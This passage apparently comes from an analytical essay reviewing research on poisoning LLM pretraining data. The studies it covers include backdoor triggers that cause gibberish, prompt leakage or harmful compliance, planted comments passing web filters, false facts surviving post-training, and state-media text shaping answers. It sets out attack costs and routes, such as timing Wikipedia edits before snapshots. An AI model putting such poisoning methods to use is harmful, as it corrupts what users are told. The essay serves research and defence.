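Suppose someone instead publishes 250 pages claiming that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest. A large corpus contains thousands of pages that imply the opposite, and training on each of them makes the true answer slightly more likely. An attacker therefore probably needs more false pages as the number of true ones grows. The gibberish experiment can't show how many more, because Souly and colleagues planted no false claims. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

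The invented reservoir closure is somewhere in between. Hardly any pages say that the reservoir is open, because nobody reports that, so there might be little text to contradict a few hundred false articles. But the model would have to repeat the claim in response to many differently worded questions, whereas the gibberish backdoor depended on one exact string.

### What survives later training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then post-train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and often on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. Post-training could remove whatever a poisoner had planted. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

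In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then applied two kinds of post-training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards.

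The gibberish trigger survived post-training best. Some post-trained models answered with gibberish every time the trigger appeared, and the effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the training tokens, about a million, were poison. A second trigger made models repeat their prompts, which could expose confidential instructions. A third was supposed to make them comply with harmful requests. Post-training removed that effect, but the trigger still often made the answers incoherent.

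The attack closest to ordinary misinformation used no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Europe or Africa is larger, and always planted the wrong answer to the factual ones. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, using 40 in training and keeping 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than clean models did. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

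This shows that a false belief can survive post-training, but planting it took a lot of text. About 100 million poisoned tokens were split among the hundred comparisons, so each had roughly a million, more than twice the total in the 250 gibberish documents. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, which doesn't mean that it would usually write that answer. Their models were trained on only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run, so their training included fewer true statements than a finished model's would.

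Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, partly through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, one of the sources they trust most, so a false edit made just before a copy is taken will stay in it even if an editor soon corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so the altered text could make up about 0.27% of the total.

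### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, used much less false text. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers describe replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. They had generated this text, 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, for five dollars. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

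There is plenty of accurate text about vaccines, so this is some evidence that a small amount of bad text can have an effect even when much other text contradicts it. However, the increase was modest, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, says the prompts were adversarial. A patient asking an ordinary question might see a smaller change.

The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language tests, so the general tests developers use to compare datasets wouldn't have revealed the problem.

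Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compared the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. The software checks the claim itself, not the reputation of its source. This works in medicine because specialists have already compiled the relevant facts, but nobody maintains a similar database for facts such as which small towns have open reservoirs.

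### Passing planted comments through real filters

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much poison would reach the training data from the open web. They studied an attacker who owns no website and posts comments under other people's articles. To simulate this without posting on live sites, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3.

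They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The general text rules then kept 28.8% of the pages with those comments, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of the pages that passed the rules, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both, so 5.5% passed all the filters. Multiplying the 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives a probability of about 0.13% that a page has comments and that a comment planted there survives extraction and filtering.

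This figure is for a web page picked at random, which usually has no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of the planted comments got through. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 random pages, but only about 6,300 pages with comments. An attacker who also chose only English pages could expect nearly 10% of comments to get through, because the language filter would no longer remove most of the pages.

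The filters score each page as a whole, including both the article and the comments below it. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed the filters at a similar rate to pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%). A short false comment can therefore enter the training data if it appears under a long, well-written newspaper article.

The estimate could be too high, because many sites block automated comments or have moderators who delete them. It also applies to only one filtering pipeline. But it is more realistic than assuming that everything an attacker writes ends up in the training data, and it rules out some methods, such as advertisements, because crawlers like Common Crawl's save a page before the advertisements load.

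The researchers also tested having a language model rewrite web pages, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural text, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions and beliefs remained. Rewriting would therefore probably have protected against the 250-document attack but left much of the ordinary misinformation in place.

To see whether the comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained five sizes of model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered web text with planted comments. The comments favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the tests, the model had to assign probabilities to two statements that were identical except for the names. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's choice 50% of the time. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies:

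| Share of training tokens planted | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The comments clearly changed the base model, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept more of it, about 40% at the highest dose. The comments in this test imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels so that the comments looked like ordinary text, the largest model showed no measurable effect after instruction tuning.

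Even the lowest dose, 0.001%, would take an attacker a lot of work. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If 4% of comments got through, the attacker would have to post around 260,000 to move the finished model's preference by 2.3 percentage points. For beliefs of this kind, a commercial model would require more comments if the effect depends on the percentage of poisoned text, and about the same number if it depends on the amount.

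Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments with more suspicion. All three would make source reputation more precise, because the developer would judge a newspaper's article and a stranger's comment on it separately.

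### False facts without a trigger

The test measured only a direct preference between two statements, so the results in the table don't establish that post-training solves the problem. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that direct questions can miss some of the effects of false training data.

Eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, were trained further on text containing false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. For comparison, copies of the models were trained on the same text with the true capitals. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

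So a thousand false statements can overturn a fact as well documented as the capital of France. However, the conditions were unusually favourable to the attacker, because the models were trained on the false statements in concentrated form after their original training had finished. If the false statements were scattered through pretraining, true ones would work against them throughout.

The researchers then had the models play a game in which a simple program must pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each card has a code of seven ones and zeros, which lists the answers that would be correct if that city were the capital. The program picks the card whose code is closest to the model's answers.

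Any two codes differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The false capital can win only if it matches at least three of the four answers that separate it from the true one, or matches two and wins a tie-break. The game therefore tests whether the model applies the false fact consistently.

After poisoned training, the program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training, but the poisoned models also caused other mistakes. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Many of the extra errors were therefore cities that nobody had planted, so someone investigating them would have little reason to suspect poisoning. These errors may have occurred because a mixture of answers based on the true and false capitals pointed to a third city.

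The researchers also found that some models passed the direct test but still caused wrong decisions. In one set of runs with 500 false statements per country, a small model favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program had switched from the true capital to the false one. The false statements had greatly narrowed the model's preference for the true capital in those cases without reversing it. Later training on the true facts restored the direct answers but did not correct the decisions.

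Tian and Rizoiu also tested a false claim, spread on Facebook during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained models on the false posts, corrected versions or unrelated text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

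Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 for models trained on unrelated text. Most of those 15 answers were to prompts that hadn't mentioned arson. Some models no longer gave the figure of 183 but still mentioned arson arrests. When the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24 but kept the wording about arrests, the models still claimed that people had been arrested for arson. A developer who checked only for the false number would have missed these claims.

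The false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens in this extra training, over a thousand times the share in the vaccine study. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model retains from a misleading story than of how many Facebook posts it would take to affect a commercial assistant.

### Ordinary low-quality text

Most poor web text isn't written to change a model's answers. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested its effect in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* They further trained existing models on posts from X (formerly Twitter) that they classed as junk, either because they were short and very popular or because their content was sensational or shallow. They trained other copies of the models on the same amount of text from better posts. As the share of short, popular posts rose from 0% to 100%, scores on a reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2, and scores on a test of finding information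 in long texts fell from 84.4 to 52.3. Additional training on instructions and clean text repaired only part of the damage.

These are large drops, but no developer trains a model on only popular posts. A model just trained on many very short texts may also get worse at long reasoning because the texts were short, regardless of their quality. The tests measured reasoning and the use of long documents, so they can't show whether the models became more likely to repeat falsehoods. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that junk mixed into pretraining may do less damage.

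Junk can also do harm by taking up training that a model could have used for learning useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The useful biographies came up repeatedly, while the junk covered so many different people that a model had almost no chance to learn about any of them.

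When junk made up seven-eighths of the text and each useful biography appeared 100 times, the models stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Repeating the useful biographies more often reduced the loss. A much simpler change also recovered much of the lost knowledge. The researchers put a marker at the start of every useful document, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. This worked even though they never specified that the marker meant the text was useful.

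### How a model can learn from a domain name

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes how to do this with real web pages. Training sets based on Common Crawl usually include each page's address, so the developer can put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before the text. The model reads this line but learns to predict only the text after it. The developer leaves out the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model also works on prompts without one.

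At the start of training, the regional paper's domain name doesn't help the model predict the text that follows. Given the name, the model predicts the first words of an article and gets them wrong, and the software adjusts the model's parameters, including those that link the name to the text after it. After many articles, the model has learned to predict local news in the paper's usual style when it sees the name, which is enough to improve its predictions.

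The name can also affect how much the model learns from each page. Storing facts from the regional paper reduces later errors if other pages often repeat them, but storing a spam site's random details doesn't help if they never come up again. Without names, the model can distinguish the two kinds of page only by their text. Adding names lets training strengthen the storage of facts that follow the regional paper's name and weaken it for those that follow the spam site's.

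This process rewards text that helps to predict other text, whether or not it is true. The regional paper's facts may appear elsewhere because they are correct and other people report them, but a propaganda network's claims also appear elsewhere because the network repeats them on hundreds of sites. A model trained with domain names might therefore learn to store claims from those sites too. Deduplication would only partly reduce this risk.

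The follow-up studies support the basic method. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, on average across nine tests. Giving the model each page's educational quality score, or labels for its topic and format, made no noticeable difference. This may be because a classifier computes the quality score from the page alone, so the score adds little to the text the model already has. An address connects the page with everything else in the training data from the same site.

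However, some of the benefit comes from information about the page's subject rather than the site's reputation. *Beyond URLs* (2025) split web addresses into the opening "https://", the domain and the remainder, which often names the page's subject. Models trained with only the opening did no better than ordinary models and averaged 46.6 on nine tests, while those trained with only the domain averaged 47.2. The remainder also helped, but neither it nor the domain alone helped as much as the full address.

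Labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examines this with artificial languages whose rules the researchers had written, so they could check exactly what each model had learned. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage, probably because a model that usually gets a label has less need to learn the clues in the text. This could matter for assistants, since a one-line question is a short passage with no label.

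### When a trusted label is attached to false text

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model treats reliable sources differently because they are reliable, which better test scores don't show. They replaced the names of well-known people with meaningless strings and trained models on statements about who each string referred to. Every statement began with one of two random tags. The training data also contained questions and answers about the same people, which agreed with the statements with the first tag and contradicted those with the second.

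The researchers then trained the models on statements about new strings, again with both tags but without any questions and answers. When asked about the new strings, the models were more likely to give answers based on statements with the first tag, although nothing in the statements themselves showed which were correct. The models had learned from the earlier examples that text with the first tag was a better guide to the answers, and this affected what they learned from the new statements.

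This is the most encouraging result for the idea that models can learn source reputation without a list of approved sites. It came from fine-tuning with artificial tags that were either always reliable or always unreliable, whereas a real newspaper is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But if something similar happens with domain names, a model could learn to rely more on the regional paper than on the fake one because the regional paper's past articles agreed with most of the model's other training data.

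The same result suggests that if someone took over the regional paper and published false articles, such as a claim that the town's reservoir had closed, the model would probably learn more from them than from identical articles on a new site. The false articles would have the same domain name as years of accurate reporting about other things. Later text that contradicted them could weaken the association, but in a data void there may be no such text.

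## Audits of trained models: new propaganda sites compared with state-controlled media

Training experiments show what a model can learn from text that researchers have chosen. To find out what existing models have learned from real propaganda, researchers look for known articles in a public collection such as Common Crawl, then test whether the models can reproduce them.

Two teams published audits in 2026. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for Russian and Chinese influence operations. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from training data to the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. Both teams found that models had memorised text from state-controlled media. DFRLab found no trace of a newer propaganda site in the model it tested,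 but its comparison of that site with state-controlled media was far from equal.

### How a memorisation test works

The researcher gives the model the opening words of an article, with search switched off, and lets it continue. If the model writes out the rest almost word for word, its developer very probably trained it on that text.

A model's word-for-word completion of a passage is stronger evidence that it was trained on the document when the text is hard to predict. Suppose a model that was not trained on an article could predict each next word with a probability of 50%. Its chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. But if the passage is a legal notice or a political slogan, and the model can predict each word with a probability of 99%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so it could complete the passage without having been trained on that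 document.

Researchers usually accept near copies. Waight and colleagues used the normalised edit distance, which counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

distance = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / length of the longer text

Identical texts have a distance of 0. The team treated anything below 0.4 as memorised, because research assistants who compared pairs by hand found many more false matches above that level.

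A successful test doesn't show which website the text came from. If fifty sites had copied the fake newspaper's article about the reservoir, a model could recite it even though the developer had blocked the newspaper. A successful test also doesn't show that the article affects the model's answers. A model might continue the article when given its first sentence but, when asked about the reservoir, correctly answer that it is open.

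A test that finds no memorised text is harder to interpret. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with 6 billion parameters could reproduce only about 1% of its training data, although larger models memorise more and all models memorise repeated text more readily. A developer may therefore have trained a model on thousands of pages that no such test will reveal. Those pages can still affect answers. Tian and Rizoiu found that models no longer gave a false figure for arson arrests but still mentioned the arrests.

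### DFRLab's audit of Russian and Chinese operations

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ended in December 2023. As a base model, it suits this test better than an assistant would.

The researchers began with the Pravda network, whose articles also appear in assistants' search results. Common Crawl's archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators make copying easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers to fetch. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl also began ranking the domain higher in late 2024. Since Common Crawl ranks domains by their links, other sites had probably started linking to it.

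DFRLab says this concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russia. This is a prediction, because nearly all the articles appeared after Llama's training data ended. Common Crawl saves roughly 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 Pravda articles are about one in 600,000 of a year's pages. The Olmo team's pipeline kept about 4% of documents after filtering and deduplication. At that rate, about 1,500 Pravda articles would remain, although fluent English news would probably pass the filters more often than average. The remaining articles would most affect answers about claims that few other pages discuss.

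For comparison, the researchers used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. When the researchers prompted Llama with the opening, the model reproduced the rest almost verbatim.

The researchers then tried to get Llama to reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation known as Doppelgänger. They couldn't get it to reproduce any, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023.

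The Chinese material came from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Many of their sites load articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such code, so it saved only an empty template, without the article text, for every page that DFRLab checked. The firms had unintentionally kept those articles out of training data taken from Common Crawl.

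However, the same sites carried paid press releases as ordinary text. In one from March 2023, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, timed to coincide with an American summit on democracy. Llama reproduced this release almost verbatim. It could also supply phone numbers and addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge.

| Material | Pages in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
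|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| One RT article | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 in 2023 | No articles reproduced |
| Glassbridge sites' own articles | Page templates without text | No articles reproduced |
| CGTN press release | Archived as readable text | Reproduced almost verbatim |

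The contrast between RT and Reliable Russian News does not establish that established outlets get through more easily, because the 17 archived copies from RT were all of one article, while the 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News were spread over the whole site. If Common Crawl had saved each of that site's articles only once or twice, Llama would probably have failed to reproduce them even if Meta had trained it on every one. DFRLab takes the failure as a sign that Meta's filters kept the site out, which is possible, but the test can't distinguish filtering from a failure to memorize.

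Other websites may also have copied the RT article more widely. Copying would also explain the press release, since companies pay distribution services to put the same announcement on many sites. Llama memorised the phone numbers of little-known public relations firms as well, which is hard to explain by reputation because their publishers are not trusted outlets.

The audit covered only a few articles and one model, which DFRLab describes as roughly two generations behind the newest systems. A fairer test would take, say, 200 articles each from RT and Reliable Russian News, match them by date, length and number of copies on the web, and run them through several models. If the models still reproduced RT's articles more often, that would be good evidence that developers' filters or the training process had favoured RT.

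DFRLab also concludes that propaganda has compromised training data. It has good evidence that Llama's training data included the RT article. But the researchers didn't report asking the model about biological laboratories in Ukraine, so the audit doesn't show whether the article changed the model's answers.

### Chinese state media in a public training set

In six studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues tried to link state media to language models' answers. They started with two collections of Chinese articles. One contained 530,694 articles printed in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, which earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers call both collections state-coordinated media.

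For the first study, they searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. They broke every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences using cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice within either document, the formula is

similarity = s / √(m × n)

where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 400 sequences each would have to share 80. If the web page were four times as long as the article, they would have to share 160, or 40% of the article.

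To check the cut-off, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The first judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, text had been copied from one document to the other or from a shared source. The second put the figure at 94.8%.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the search term. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The higher rates for political documents matter for attempts to influence a model's answers about the Communist Party, because the model learns about the Party mainly from pages that mention it.

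The researchers compare the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, which gives the much-quoted figure that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Wikipedia. This comparison includes copies of state media on any website but excludes copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. That is still a large difference, since the two collections they searched for were similar in size.

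OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered out all such documents, so the team next tested the companies' models.

### What ChatGPT and Claude had memorised

For the second study, Waight and colleagues used lasso regression, a statistical method, to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media. They also picked a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

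The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. The ordinary phrases were a demanding comparison because they included text that appears on many sites, such as notices that a website doesn't endorse the views in an article. These rates exclude cases in which a model refused to answer.

Many of the state media phrases were slogans, such as lists of principles to uphold under Xi Jinping's guidance. A model could learn these from a university website or a student's essay without being trained on a scripted newspaper article. The team checked whether the phrases were easier to predict than ordinary ones and found that they weren't. Even so, a model's ability to recite slogans is weak evidence that a company trained it on whole state media articles.

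They therefore ran a stricter test with 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They took a random passage of three consecutive sentences from each article and gave the models the first half of the passage. The five models reproduced 37 different passages between them, about 0.6%. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26 of these, and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet reproduced one.

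The researchers present this as proof that companies had used some full articles, not as an estimate of how many. A few of the passages are weaker evidence because their wording is formulaic. Four of the models completed a message of condolence from Xi to Vladimir Putin after a passenger plane caught fire in Moscow. Xi's message to Lebanon's president after the 2020 explosion in Beirut uses nearly the same wording, so a model that had learned several such messages could complete another. Other passages were less formulaic.

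Some of the memorised passages from state media are accurate. Xi did send the condolences, and another passage correctly reported a cut in interest rates. A developer who removed every scripted article would lose accurate reports along with the propaganda.

### Training a model on scripted news

Memorisation can't show that state media changed a model's opinions, so the third study was an experiment. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained each copy of it on one of three kinds of Chinese text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted news in topic, date and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state media.

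The researchers saved each copy every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same training in following English instructions. They then asked each version and the original model 144 questions about Chinese politics. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

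One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democracy. When trained instead on the same number of unscripted articles, it also answered no, but called the political system a hybrid. The model trained on ordinary web text still answered yes.

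State-controlled newspapers wrote both the scripted and the unscripted articles, and both sets covered similar events, so the difference in their effects comes from more than the subject or the language. Scripted articles may have a stronger effect because they repeat the same phrases, although the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also the order of how many tokens they share with the simplified Chinese training articles. English answers shifted too, but less than Chinese ones.

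As in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the added text came at the end of training, which made the model easier to influence than a commercial one would be. The original model had also been trained on little Chinese text that could counterbalance the addition. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they stress that they don't know how closely their experiments resemble commercial training.

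### The same question in Chinese and English

If training on state media mainly affects answers in the language of that media, commercial models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. The researchers then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was the original.

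For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. So the model's Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about every subject.

The team then used language models as judges to compare more systems. These are the shares of questions about China on which the judge preferred the Chinese answer:

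| Model | More favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger or newer model had the bigger gap, perhaps because better models learn more of what is particular to each language's text. Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not consistently to Britain or the United States.

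The researchers had written these questions themselves, so the fifth study used ones that real users had asked. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The team found that, in a sample of political requests from WildChat, only 30% were for information or opinions, while half were for written material such as school essays and work documents. A favourable slant could therefore reach readers who had never used the assistant and didn't know it had helped write the text.

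Neither study shows which answer was more accurate. English-language text has its own slant, and a more favourable answer in Chinese might sometimes be the more accurate one. The gap could also come partly from Chinese people who write positively about their country without instruction from the state. This is plausible because, in the third study, ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama's answers more favourable.

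### The comparison across 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues checked whether the pattern held outside China. They chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country. This excludes languages such as Spanish, in which many governments and independent publishers produce text. A single government has far more control over what people can publish in Vietnamese or Turkmen.

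The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, with about 134 questions per country. They asked each question in English and in the national language, and a language model judged which answer was more favourable to the country. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to give the favourable answer in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, the models' answers were similar in both languages or less favourable in the national language. The general pattern held when the national language was compared with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

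This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. Companies may, for example, put less work into correcting their models' answers in Turkmen than in Norwegian. The team checked whether the models were simply more positive in certain languages by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern appeared only for questions about the language's own country, so a general difference in tone is a less likely explanation.

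The researchers say that none of the six studies is decisive alone and that each has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems reasonable for China, where they found the text in a public training set and passages of it in commercial models, and showed by experiment that it can change answers. For the 37 countries in the sixth study, they found only the difference in answers.

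The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared. The researchers have since repeated their work with recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and added models from DeepSeek and xAI (*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Good Authority, 2026). With GPT-5.5, then ChatGPT's latest model, they found the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. They report that the findings "hold steady", so newer training methods hadn't removed this pattern by May 2026.

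They also say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. The Chinese government scripted its news for Chinese readers, and developers copied it because it was free and plentiful. A government that set out to influence models might have more influence, or companies might notice and start filtering its text.

A government can affect a model through regulation as well as training data, and China regulates DeepSeek directly. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, the judge found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. This gap was larger than the gap between languages within either American company's models.

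### Why blocking state media's websites removes little of their text

The obvious defence is to exclude state media's websites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a step in this direction, filtering Russian state propaganda out of a multilingual model's training data. It cites the Latvian media regulator's restrictions on domains linked to Russian state-controlled media as a reason to treat Russian text with particular care.

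A filter based on domains would miss most of the matching Chinese text. Waight and colleagues compiled a list of 3,383 mainland Chinese news websites and added government web addresses, but only 12.2% of the matching documents came from these sites. The rest were on company websites, blogs and other pages that don't look like state media.

The ten domains with the most matches include those of the state news agency Xinhua and the central government, but also those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The manufacturer's site had 1,571 matching pages, the same number as the site of the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. A blocklist of propaganda outlets would probably omit the manufacturer.

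The ten domains together supplied about 21,400 matching documents, or 0.7% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher because some documents in the collection lacked usable addresses. Blocking the ten worst domains would still leave nearly all of the matching text in place.

Blocking every site on the researchers' list wouldn't help much either. It would remove 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, because government and news sites publish a lot of other material. The share matching state-coordinated media would fall only from 1.64% of all the Chinese documents to about 1.56% of those that remained.

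These figures probably make domain filters look slightly worse than they are, since the list must have missed some government and news sites. Most matching pages contain only sections of overlapping text, not full reprints. Some are long pages that include unrelated material, and others use standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet. The researchers think this spread of official language causes more matches than Common Crawl's copying of newspapers that carry scripts.

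In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the general information environment. By then, a reader or a filter has little reason to connect the page with the government, and a source's reputation is only useful if the text can be traced back to that source.

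This may also explain why tests find that models memorise state-controlled media so well. A government can have dozens of newspapers print identical text, which gives other sites many opportunities to copy it. If so, the advantage comes from the number of copies rather than any one newspaper's reputation, and controlling a single established outlet might not have the same effect.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) show what domain counts alone reveal about state media in training data. They matched 1,183 state media addresses with pages in FineWeb, a large public training set based on Common Crawl, and its multilingual version. They classed the outlets as independent, such as the BBC, or state-controlled, such as RT.

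By this domain count, state media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams used different collections and definitions, so copying may not explain the whole difference. But a domain count leaves out the machinery manufacturer's pages, however much official text they contain.

Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to just over 0.01%.

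Most of the late change happened after mid-2024, when independent publishers began blocking crawlers in large numbers. The number of pages from these publishers fell several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed much less. So the concern that respected publishers would opt out and leave propaganda behind has come true for this part of the web. A developer could partly reverse the change by licensing text from the publishers that left, but not by blocking RT.

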